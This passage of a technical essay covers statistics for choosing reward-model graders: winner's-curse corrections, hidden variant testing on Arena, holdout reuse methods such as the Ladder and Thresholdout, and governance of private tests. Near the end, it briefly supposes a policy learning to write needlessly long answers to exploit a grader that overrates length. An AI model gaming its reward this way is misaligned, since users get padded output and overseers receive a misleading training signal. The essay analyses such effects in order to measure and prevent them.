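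A new benchmark also doesn't stay unseen for long. Most of RewardBench 2's prompts were unpublished when it came out in June 2025, but any developer could have trained on them since then. A closed benchmark avoids this for longer. The invented team can't undo the tuning of its top-ranked grader, so it needs to test that grader on questions that played no part in the two revisions.

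## Correcting a score for the number of graders tried

The leader's 81.0% would probably be too high even if nobody had tuned any of the invented team's twenty graders to the benchmark. A grader's score depends partly on which questions the benchmark contains, so picking the highest score selects partly for luck, as in the regressional Goodhart effect. A grader's true accuracy is the share of questions it would get right over an endless supply of similar ones. On average, the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy, and that excess is the selection inflation. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

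A single grader has about an even chance of scoring above its true accuracy. If twenty equally good graders have independent sampling errors, the chance that none of them scores above its true accuracy is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

### The noise in one score

To estimate the inflation, a team first needs the standard error of a score, which is roughly the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy. Suppose a grader has probability p of getting an item right. Its result on that item is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of that:

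$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 81% on 1,000 items, this gives 1.24 percentage points.

RewardBench 2 needs one more step, because its overall score is the plain average of six domain scores. Dividing the sum of the six scores by 6 divides the variance by 36, so

$$SE = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{6}\frac{p_d(1-p_d)}{n_d}}$$

where p_d is the accuracy in domain d and n_d is its number of items. If a grader stands at 76% in every domain, the standard error is 1.19 points. (This treats the domain on questions with several valid answers as plain accuracy, although it has its own scoring rule.) The domain sizes come from Malik and colleagues, and the last column follows from the formula.

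| Domain | Items | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 8% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 22% |
| Mathematics | 183 | 20% |
| Safety | 450 | 8% |
| Staying on topic | 495 | 7% |
| Several valid answers | 102 | 35% |

The three smallest domains hold 24% of the items but produce 77% of the variance. Pooling all 1,865 items into one accuracy would lower the standard error to 0.99 points. Real graders' accuracy varies widely by domain, but this changes the standard error little. The eighth-place grader in the published table has scores that range from 37.2% on precise instructions to 95.8% on safety, and its standard error is 1.12 points. It leads the next two graders by 0.2 points.

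Both formulas assume that the items are independent. Items that share a source text or a template tend to be right or wrong together, so 1,000 of them may carry only as much information as a few hundred independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which treat each such group as a unit. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites Miller in noting that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. A judge adds more noise if its verdicts change between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that held for the invented team, its standard error would be between 2 and 3 points instead of 1.2.

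### The best of twenty equal graders

If twenty graders have the same true accuracy and their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score will be on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. With RewardBench 2's standard error of 1.19 points, the top grader's score would overstate its accuracy by an average of 2.2 points.

| Graders tried | Average top score, in standard errors above the truth | Inflation on RewardBench 2 |
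|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.0 points |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of graders tried, and the first few extra candidates add the most. Even a team that tries only five prompts for its judge will have a score inflated enough to be worth correcting.

Candidates on a real leaderboard differ in quality, and weak ones have no chance of winning by luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) use resampling to estimate the inflation on actual leaderboards, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks on which 173 systems had results in February 2026. They draw 268 of the tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the systems again on that draw. They then measure how far the winner's score on the draw exceeds its score on the full benchmark. The estimated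 inflation is the average excess over 5,000 draws, scaled down because a smaller set of tasks is noisier.

For SWE-bench Verified, the estimated inflation was 0.9 points, and subtracting it lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. If all 173 systems had been equally good and independent, the inflation would have been about 4.9 points. But 0.9 points is still large for that leaderboard, since seven of the 13 increases in its top score during 2025 were smaller.

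The correction to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks, and the largest was on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. Xu and colleagues checked the method by choosing a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring it on the other half. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after. None of the 14 benchmarks tests graders, but the calculation needs only a table of each candidate's result on each item, which any team choosing a grader already has.

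### Separating quality, benchmark-specific gain and noise

Resampling corrects only for luck in the draw of questions. It leaves benchmark-specific gain in place, because a grader fitted to the benchmark does well on every resample. To include that gain, write candidate i's public score as

$$S_i = \mu + Q_i + B_i + E_i$$

Here μ is the average score of all candidates, Q is how far the grader's true quality lies above or below the average, B does the same for its benchmark-specific gain, and E is sampling noise. True quality means accuracy on new questions from outside the benchmark. If the three parts are independent and normally distributed, each accounts on average for a share of the winner's lead equal to its share of the variance. For quality,

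$$E[Q_i \mid S_i] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_B^2+\sigma_E^2}\,(S_i-\mu)$$

Suppose that among the invented team's candidates, quality and benchmark-specific gain each have a standard deviation of 2 points, and noise has one of 1.2. The variances are 4, 4 and 1.44, which add up to 9.44, so the scores have a standard deviation of 3.07 points. The best of twenty should score about 5.7 points (1.87 × 3.07) above the average candidate. Quality makes up 4/9.44, or 42%, of the variance, so the winner is only about 2.4 points better than average in quality. Another 2.4 points are benchmark-specific gain, and 0.9 are luck.

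If the twenty graders average 75.3%, the leader's 81.0% is 5.7 points above the average, and the best estimate of its accuracy on new questions is 77.7%. That estimate is too high if tuning has raised all twenty scores, because the model measures gain only relative to the average. The runner-up scored 80.2%, and its estimated accuracy is 77.4%. The leader's public lead of 0.8 points becomes an expected lead of 0.3, and there is about a 44% chance that the runner-up is the better grader.

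Enlarging the benchmark with more items of the same kind helps surprisingly little:

| Benchmark | Winner appears above average by | Winner is really better by |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 5.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 4,000 items | 5.4 points | 2.6 points |
| Unlimited items | 5.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 items, no benchmark-specific gain | 4.4 points | 3.2 points |

Quadrupling the number of benchmark items halves the noise, from 1.2 points to 0.6, but doesn't change the benchmark-specific gain. Removing that gain lowers the winning score but results in a better grader. A team that could see true quality would choose a grader 3.7 points above average. Choosing by public score achieves about two-thirds of that improvement, which is still far better than choosing at random.

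Trying more candidates also improves the choice of grader, even though it makes the winning score less trustworthy. With 100 graders instead of twenty, the winner would on average be 3.3 points better than a typical candidate, but would appear 7.7 points better.

The standard deviations of 2 points are invented, and the team couldn't have worked them out from its public scores. Those scores give the total spread, and the standard error formula gives the noise. Removing the noise leaves a spread of 2.8 points, but only results on other data can show how much of that is quality and how much is gain.

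The result also depends on assuming that quality and gain are independent. Tuning a grader to a benchmark may make it less accurate elsewhere, which would make the correlation negative. At a correlation of −0.5, the winner would appear 4.4 points above average but be only 1.6 points better. A positive correlation is also plausible, since developers who are good at building graders may also be good at fitting them to tests. At +0.5, the winner would actually be 3.1 points better than average.

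### Candidates that resemble each other

Checkpoints from the same training run, or one judge with different prompts, will get many of the same questions wrong, so the team's twenty candidates are not twenty independent tries.

Shared luck raises or lowers all the scores together, so it can't help one grader beat another. If the noise in every pair of graders' scores has correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For twenty equally good graders on RewardBench 2, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the inflation from 2.2 points to 1.6, and a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to 0.7.

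In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured such correlations in 12 families of related language models on a public leaderboard. The family averages ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and the median of 0.71 would bring the 2.2 points down to 1.2. They also calculated that trying 27 related variants increases the lead needed to be convincing as much as trying 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike the variants are.

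The correction has to use the correlation between graders on the score that ranks them. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained themselves, the correlation was about 0.90 over all items pooled but only 0.46 for the average of the two tests. The smaller test, in mathematics, had 9% of the items but produced 91% of the average's variance, and the models agreed less on it. The same could happen with RewardBench 2, where small domains also produce most of the noise. A team that measured agreement over all 1,865 items might conclude that its graders were nearly identical and correct too little.

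Similar quality has the opposite effect from similar luck, because the ranking then depends mostly on gain and noise. If most of the candidates are siblings and their true quality varies by 1 point instead of 2, while gain and noise vary as before, the winner will appear 4.7 points above average but be only 0.7 points better.

### Hidden variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers rarely reveal how many variants they tried before choosing one. The best-documented case is that of language models on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into scores, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

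Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected 5,864 of these contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They traced 27 private variants to Meta, just before it released Llama 4, along with 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on the site's image leaderboard. Some of these attributions may be wrong, because they rely on the models' answers about themselves. Developers could see the private scores and publish only the best. According to the paper's conference abstract, one provider tested 27 variants before making one public, in second place. The paper discloses that many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

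Singh et al. and LMArena's operators disagree about how much this practice raised the published scores. Singh et al. simulated a developer that tests more and more variants and keeps the best. Their paper's main text puts the gain at about 50 points after 20 variants, but a summary box puts it at about 100 after 10. The operators' reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with sampling noise. The operators argue that a benchmark is meant to find variants that are really better. In their own simulation, with identical variants, the best of 50 gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

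The operators are right about the simulation, and a rough calculation supports their figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants should look about 14 points too good. With 1,000 votes, it would look about 25 points too good. An error of that size is well below 100 points but enough to change the order of closely matched models.

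Singh and colleagues also ran two experiments on the live site. In the first, they submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The operators replied that the two scores' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. They are right, but the objection still holds, because a developer who publishes only the 1069 benefits from that noise. In the second, two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is about twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference as well as luck.

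The operators' main defence is that Arena keeps collecting votes. Fresh votes gradually outweigh the lucky early ones, so the selection inflation fades. But fresh votes from the same visitors don't remove benchmark-specific gain, such as the gain from customising a model to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta had listed a model customised in this way and should have made this clearer.

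A training experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests how large such a gain can be. They trained three versions of a model on different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model, while the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena's operators point out that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes on the site. The experiment still shows that training on data resembling a benchmark can double a model's win rate on that kind of test without improving its general knowledge.

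Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every variant's score permanently and to cap private testing, for instance at three variants per developer at a time. The site chose a milder remedy, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Since 18 September 2025 it has marked the score of any model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. In July 2026 it also recalculated one model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy dated 30 April, still lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately. The label deals reasonably well with the noise in a published score, but readers still can't see how many variants a developer tried.

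Grader benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 are more exposed to hidden selection than Arena. A developer can test a hundred graders in private, and no operator has a record of the tests. The questions are also fixed, so a score inflated by luck stays inflated for as long as it is listed.

### What to report

A team that publishes or acts on a winning score should first state how many candidates it tried. The count should include every checkpoint, prompt and data mix whose score could have affected the choice. The invented team should report twenty candidates, and add that it revised its data twice after reading earlier graders' mistakes. The calculations above don't cover those revisions, because they assume the team fixed its set of candidates in advance. For the same reason, Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers for the number of candidates and a record of how they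 fixed the set.

When the number of tries is unknown, a reader can estimate how many hidden tries it would take to make a lead unconvincing. Yang and Chen did this for the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three of 394 leads over the next-ranked developer's model passed an ordinary significance test, even before correcting for hidden variants. By their simplest calculation, the top model's lead would still be convincing if its developer had tried as many as 13 to 17 variants, depending on how similar they were, but not if it had tried 27.

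The team should also report an interval for the winner's lead, which is more useful than separate intervals for each score. Because the graders answer the same questions, the team should compare them item by item, as Miller recommends. Suppose the invented leader is right and the runner-up wrong on 79 items, and the reverse is true on 71. The lead is 8 items in 1,000, or 0.8 points. Its standard error is about √150 / 1,000, or 1.2 points, compared with 1.8 if the team had treated the two scores as independent. The 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.2 points, so this result doesn't establish which grader is better. Correcting for having picked the top two out of twenty would widen the interval further.

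Finally, the team should score the winner on fresh data. Holding back half of the public benchmark would remove the luck, but not the gain from any quirks the grader has learned to exploit, because both halves would share them. New questions from a different source can expose both. If the model above is right, the leader should score about 77.7% on them. With 500 new items, the 95% interval would extend 3.7 points on either side, enough to show that 81.0% was probably too high but not to separate the leader from the runner-up. The team also has to commit to its grader before seeing the new results. If it scores all twenty graders on the new items and switches to whichever comes first, the new winning score will be inflated too.

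## Keeping a private test and limiting how often it is used

New labelled questions are expensive, so few teams will want to use them only once. The invented team will probably test a revised grader on the same questions next month, and another the month after. Each result influences what the team builds next, so its later graders begin to fit the quirks of those questions. Researchers call this adaptive data analysis. Hiding the questions doesn't prevent the problem, because the scores alone carry information about the labels.

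### Why reuse wears out a test

Consider first a team that fixes all its candidates before it sees any result. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for this case. If the team scores k graders on n items, the chance that any score misses the grader's true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2k·e^(−2ε²n). Setting that chance to 5% and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

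For twenty graders and 1,000 items, ε is 5.8 percentage points, and for a million graders it is 9.4. These figures are much larger than the typical errors in the previous section because they hold for all the graders at once and for any true accuracy. ε grows only as √(log k / n), so testing more candidates adds little to it, provided they are all fixed in advance.

If each grader depends on earlier scores, the bound has to cover every grader the team might have submitted. A score on 1,000 items can take 1,001 values, so there are 1,001 possible second graders, about a million possible third graders, and 1,001^(k−1) possible graders in round k. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses this way of counting. The logarithm of the count is proportional to k, so the error bound grows roughly as √(k/n), where n is the number of items. For twenty graders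 submitted one after another, the bound is 26 points instead of 5.8.

### The majority-vote attack

A weak guarantee doesn't prove that large errors occur. Blum and Hardt therefore describe an attack that produces them. Suppose a private test consists of pairs, and a developer submits an A or a B for each pair and learns only how many are right. The developer submits random answers several times, keeps the submissions that scored above chance, and takes a majority vote of those on each question. Here is an invented example with ten questions:

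| Submission | Answers | Right | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden labels | A B A A B B A B A B | | |
| 1 | A B B A A B A A A A | 6 | Yes |
| 2 | B A A B B A A A B B | 4 | No |
| 3 | A A A A B A A B B B | 7 | Yes |
| 4 | A A B A A A B A B B | 3 | No |
| 5 | A B A B B B B A B B | 6 | Yes |
| Majority of 1, 3 and 5 | A B A A B B A A B B | 8 | |

The final submission gets 80% without any knowledge of the subject, and the same method of guessing would get 50% on new questions. The score is high because each kept submission is, by luck, right slightly more often than wrong, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

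On a test of 1,000 pairs, the attack needs more submissions but still works. The table compares the attack's expected score with the score a developer could expect from submitting random candidates fixed in advance and keeping the one that scores highest.

| Random submissions | Luckiest single submission | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 400 | 55% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |

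An honest analyst can do much the same thing by accident, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-back test records, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. The analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-back records, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

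Someone building a grader might try fifty small changes to the training data, keep those that raise the private score, and combine them in the final training run. Some of those changes will have raised the score only by luck, which will inflate the final grader's private score.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a program that stands between the developer and the private test. Whoever holds the test sets a step size, such as 2 percentage points. The program measures each new grader's accuracy and compares it with the last score it released. If the new grader is better by more than the step, the program rounds its accuracy to the nearest multiple of the step and releases that. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. Five invented submissions would go like this:

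| Submission | Accuracy (hidden from the developer) | Accuracy needed for a new score | Score returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3% | Any | 72% |
| 2 | 73.1% | Above 74% | 72% |
| 3 | 74.9% | Above 74% | 74% |
| 4 | 70.2% | Above 76% | 74% |
| 5 | 76.8% | Above 76% | 76% |

Submission 2 improved on the first and submission 4 was the worst, but the developer saw only the old score both times. Repeating the old score hides the small differences that the majority vote exploits. With a step of 2 points, the program can release only about 50 new scores, however many graders the developer submits. This leaves far fewer possible sequences of feedback, and far fewer graders for the bound to cover.

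Blum and Hardt prove that, with k submissions and n test items, the best released score stays within an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best grader's true accuracy. This bound grows slowly with the number of submissions, because k appears only inside the logarithm. But because of the cube root, halving the error takes about eight times as many items, instead of the four times a square root would require.

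The Ladder's guarantee is too weak to be useful for a small team. With 20 submissions and 1,000 items, it limits the error to about 30 points even at the best step size, which is no better than the 26 points for plain reuse. The Ladder's guarantee is stronger under heavy use. At 1,000 submissions, its limit is about 36 points, while the limit for plain reuse is above 100 points, the largest possible error.

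The results in practice are more encouraging. Blum and Hardt ran the majority-vote attack against a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 labels. The attack badly distorted ordinary scores but biased the Ladder's only slightly. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition website. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original, with only a few changes in the top ten. They used a version of the Ladder that sets its own step, equal to one standard error of the item-by-item difference between the new submission and the best so far. The invented leader and runner-up disagree on 150 items in 1,000, so their step would be 1.2 points.

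Later papers describe ways around the Ladder. An attacker who guesses randomly soon stops beating the best score, and so stops getting feedback. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) shows that an attacker who already knows the answers to some easy questions can get feedback again. The attacker deliberately answers those questions wrong at first, then corrects a few at a time until the program releases a new score. The number of corrections needed reveals how well the guesses on the other questions did.

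Hardt's solution adds random noise to both the comparison and the released score, which improves the error bound from about n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). In simulations, the noise that mostly stopped the majority vote would have a standard deviation of about 4.7 accuracy points on a 1,000-item test. That much noise would hide most of the differences between the invented team's graders.

*Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) reports a weakness that is more relevant to ordinary development. Whenever the Ladder releases a new score, the developer learns which change caused the improvement. The researchers simulated an analyst who adds one feature at a time and keeps whichever one triggered the last new score. The simulation had 120 records, about a third of them on the leaderboard, and none of the features was related to the outcome. After ten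 rounds, the leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4, although the expected error on new data was close to 1, about what an analyst would get by always guessing the average. Changing one thing at a time is good engineering practice, so a careful team could overfit the leaderboard this way without intending any attack. The researchers suggest releasing an average score over random resamples of the test instead of the exact score.

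### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a different program, called Thresholdout. The developer has an open set of labelled questions to use freely, and the holder has a private set. The program scores each new grader on both. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, it returns the open score, so the developer learns only that this score is roughly trustworthy. If they differ by more, it returns the private score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning scores. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that a developer can't work out a private score by gradually approaching the threshold.

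Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a grader scores 79.0% on the open set and 78.2% on the private set, the program returns 79.0% and leaves the budget unchanged. Another grader, which has overfit the open set, scores 84.5% there and 78.0% on the private set. The program might return 78.4% and reduce the budget by one.

This arrangement limits queries that reveal overfitting and leaves other queries almost unrestricted. In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the private set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. When the researchers weakly correlated 20 features with the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

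The proof requires far more data than any grader benchmark has. Taken literally, with a budget of one, it requires about 4.5 million private items to keep twenty answers within 5 points of the truth. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiments and say they did not intend the proof's values for direct use. The budget is the useful idea for choosing graders, because it makes the team decide in advance when it will stop trusting a test.

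### Years of reuse did little harm to older benchmarks

The best-known benchmarks in machine learning are still useful after years of reuse, so tests must wear out more slowly than the worst case allows. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) checked this in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, using 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle splits each test set into two parts. Competitors see their scores on the first part during the contest, and their scores on the second decide the winner. If competitors had fitted their models to the first part, their scores on the second would have been lower.

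Most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy showed little sign of overfitting. Average scores on the visible and hidden parts of the test usually differed by no more than 2 points, and neither part was more likely to have the higher score. Five competitions had larger gaps, but one of these hadn't split its data at random, and the others had very small test sets. One had only 90 visible items, and another took all its data from seven people. The researchers found some signs of overfitting among the top 10% of submissions, but the effect was typically under 1 point. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test that many people will reuse.

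In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used to compare models for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran existing models on the new sets. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

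That looks like severe overfitting, but the pattern points to another cause. Newer models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old test, so they should have lost more. In fact they lost less. On ImageNet, the relationship was close to a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

Two models 5 points apart on the old test were therefore about 5.5 points apart on the new one. The ranking also changed little. The top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third, while AlexNet, a much older model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models' accuracies were almost exactly the same as on the old test.

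Many researchers had expected reuse to cause more harm. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, says its writers were deeply surprised that so much reuse had caused so little trouble. Reuse can still be harmful. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines automatic searches for training settings, where a longer search can find settings that do better on the validation data but worse on new data. This happened in about 40% of the searches. Averaging over repeated splits of the data reduced the problem considerably.

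One plausible explanation for the good results, given in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019), is the number of possible answers. An ImageNet model chooses among 1,000 labels, so a random guess is almost never right and a score reveals little about any one image. The paper proves that an attacker needs more submissions as the number of possible labels grows. Its best attack on ImageNet started from a good model and considered only the model's two most likely labels for each uncertain image. This raised the score by about 3 points after 5,000 submissions.

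Mania and colleagues emphasise that models resemble each other. Across 66 ImageNet models, any two were both right or both wrong on the same image 85% of the time on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Testing a thousand models that make nearly the same mistakes therefore gives a researcher far fewer chances to get a high score by luck than testing a thousand unrelated ones.

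Researchers' own habits may also help. Blum and Hardt observe that researchers who pay attention only to clear improvements on the previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves.

### Whether grader benchmarks have the same protection

Some of these conditions hold for graders. Most of the leading models on RewardBench share a base model or very similar training data. The leader and runner-up in the invented example are both right or both wrong on 85% of items, the same as the ImageNet average. If their errors were independent, the figure would be about 69%.

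Other conditions are less favourable. A benchmark of pairs has only two answers per item, the least protected case in Feldman and colleagues' analysis. RewardBench 2 has four, but a good grader can usually rule out one or two of them. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 also have far fewer than the suggested 10,000 items. The smallest RewardBench 2 domain has 102, about the size of the test sets that caused problems on Kaggle.

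Access to the answers matters more than the Ladder or a limit on submissions. Kaggle hides its test labels. The ImageNet labels that Recht and colleagues checked were public, but researchers trained their models on a separate, fixed set of images and by convention left the test images out. Developers of graders choose their own training data, often from large public pools that may contain close copies of the benchmark's questions. They can fit the benchmark without using its scores, so neither measure would stop them.

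The older studies also measured only one kind of fitting, because Kaggle usually draws both parts of a test from the same source. A competitor who exploited a quirk of that source would score equally well on both parts, so comparing the scores would not reveal it. The boxed answers in RewardBench's mathematics items are such a quirk. Preferring them raised scores, and would also have raised scores on a secret half of the benchmark.

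So the Kaggle and ImageNet results are weak evidence that scores on public grader benchmarks don't include benchmark-specific gains, but they are better evidence about a private test of graders. If nobody can train on the questions and a team submits a few dozen similar graders, reusing the test will probably do little harm, even if it has far fewer than 10,000 items. The worst-case bounds are a reason to limit feedback, but they poorly predict what will happen to an honest team.

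### Who holds the data and who may query it

Whoever holds a private test should not build any of the graders it ranks. Outsiders can't see Alibaba's in-house preference set or NVIDIA's internal validation set, but both companies also build graders. Unless each company keeps its set from its own grader team, that team can tune to it as easily as to a public benchmark.

Whoever holds the private test also has to run the graders on it, or have someone independent do it. Giving out the test questions without the labels, as Kaggle does, works when the labels are hard to guess. It would work badly for graders, because a strong language model could supply most of the labels and the developer could then train on them. Developers should give the holder the grader's weights, or access to a running copy, and never see the questions.

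A test is harder to keep private when the judge runs on another company's servers, because every run sends the questions to that company. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a contest on visual puzzles, dealt with this in its 2025 benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, by keeping two hidden sets. It tested commercial models on a "semi-private" set, accepting some risk of leaks, and reserved a fully private set for the final ranking of contest entries, which it ran offline. A team could likewise reserve its most valuable questions for graders that run on its own machines.

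Funding a benchmark can also give a developer access to it. The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, with money from OpenAI. In January 2025, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that Epoch AI was preparing a holdout of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A benchmark that is closed to the public can therefore be largely open to a company whose models it tests. Anyone relying on a private score should ask which developers have seen the questions and which have seen the answers.

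For graders, *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* recommends benchmarks with closed data, and gives the data company Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards as an example to follow. The post compares the present situation to the economist George Akerlof's market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and honest sellers leave. If users can't tell a good grader from one fitted to the benchmark, developers who publish their training data are at a disadvantage and may give up. A closed test would reduce that disadvantage, because developers who keep their training data secret could no longer hide copies of the questions in it.

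Outsiders can't check the labels in a closed test, so a mistaken label may remain for years. Everyone also has to trust the holder's account of who has queried the test. Publishing a small sample of questions and a log of all queries would partly address these problems.

Regularly replacing questions can also keep a test fresh. Arena does this with little effort, because visitors keep casting new votes on new prompts. But new questions from the same writers don't remove benchmark-specific gain, and neither do new votes from the same visitors.

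The holder of a private test should retire a question when it appears in published text or in a grader's training data, when someone finds that its label is wrong, or when people who build graders have read it. The holder can also retire questions that every candidate gets right, since they no longer separate the candidates. As the ImageNet result showed, even a careful attempt to reproduce a test can make it more than 10 points harder, so a lower score on new questions may not mean that the grader is worse. The holder should run at least one old grader on both the old and new questions and compare later graders with that one.

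### A query budget for the invented team

Suppose the invented team pays for 1,500 new questions, based on real requests to its assistant, each with one right answer among four. A colleague who doesn't build graders holds them and runs all the tests. The team and the holder agree on this budget before anyone sees a result:

| Stage | Questions used | Graders tested | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|---|
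| Shortlist | 1,000 | All twenty, at the same time | The names of the best five, in alphabetical order |
| Revisions | The same 1,000 | At most six, one after another | Whether the new grader clearly beats the best so far |
| Final check | The other 500 | One | Its score, with an interval, once |

The team learns very little at each stage, which limits the number of possible outcomes. There are 15,504 ways to pick five graders from twenty, and each revision produces only a yes or a no, so the team could submit at most about 977,000 different graders in the first two stages. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of count to bound the error that feedback can cause. With this count, the formula for graders fixed in advance guarantees an error of at most 9.3 points on the 1,000 questions. If the team saw every exact score instead, the limit would be about 30 points. The actual errors will probably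 be much smaller in both cases, since the standard error of one score is about 1.3 points.

The team needs a numerical threshold for "clearly." The self-adjusting Ladder requires an improvement of one standard error, but a grader that is no better than the current best has a 16% chance of passing by luck. Over six such revisions, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. Requiring two standard errors, or about 2.4 points, reduces it to about 13%. The team will then miss many real improvements of a point or two, but a test of 1,000 questions can't reliably detect those anyway.

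Nobody on the team may read the private test questions that a grader got wrong. The calculation assumes that the team learns only the names of five graders and six yes-or-no answers, and a single look at the errors would reveal much more. The team fitted its current leader to the public benchmark by reading such errors. It should study mistakes on a separate open set, which it can read as often as it likes.

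After the final check, the team can move the 500 questions to the open set. If the result is disappointing and the team revises its grader, the holder will need 500 new questions for the next final check. When the team has used its six revisions, the other 1,000 questions are retired too. The holder keeps a dated log of every query, including failed runs and tests that somebody later decided not to count.

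Even if everyone follows these rules, the private test measures only how often the grader picks the right answer on questions like the ones in the test. Suppose none of the 1,500 questions has an answer longer than 500 words. A grader that overrates very long answers would not score any lower because of that flaw, but a policy trained against it could still learn to write 2,000 words when 200 would be enough.

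## Working out what benchmark accuracy says about training results

Suppose the invented team's final check shows that its leading grader gets 77.7% of new questions right, and that neither luck nor overfitting inflated this figure. The team still doesn't know whether that grader will train a better assistant than one that gets 75% right. To learn whether accuracy predicts training results, researchers have to train a separate policy with each grader and then measure the policies in some other way. This is expensive, so there are few such experiments, and most compare fewer than twenty graders.

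### Early experiments, in 2024

Nobody can observe true reward directly, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used one reward model as a stand-in for it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the same pool of preference pairs, but swapped the "better" and "worse" labels in a different share of the pairs for each. They then used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as graders, which gave 90 pairings. A grader's accuracy was how often it ranked two RewardBench answers in the same order as the stand-in.

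To score the resulting policy, Wen and colleagues compared its gain in true reward with the gain from optimising against the true reward itself:

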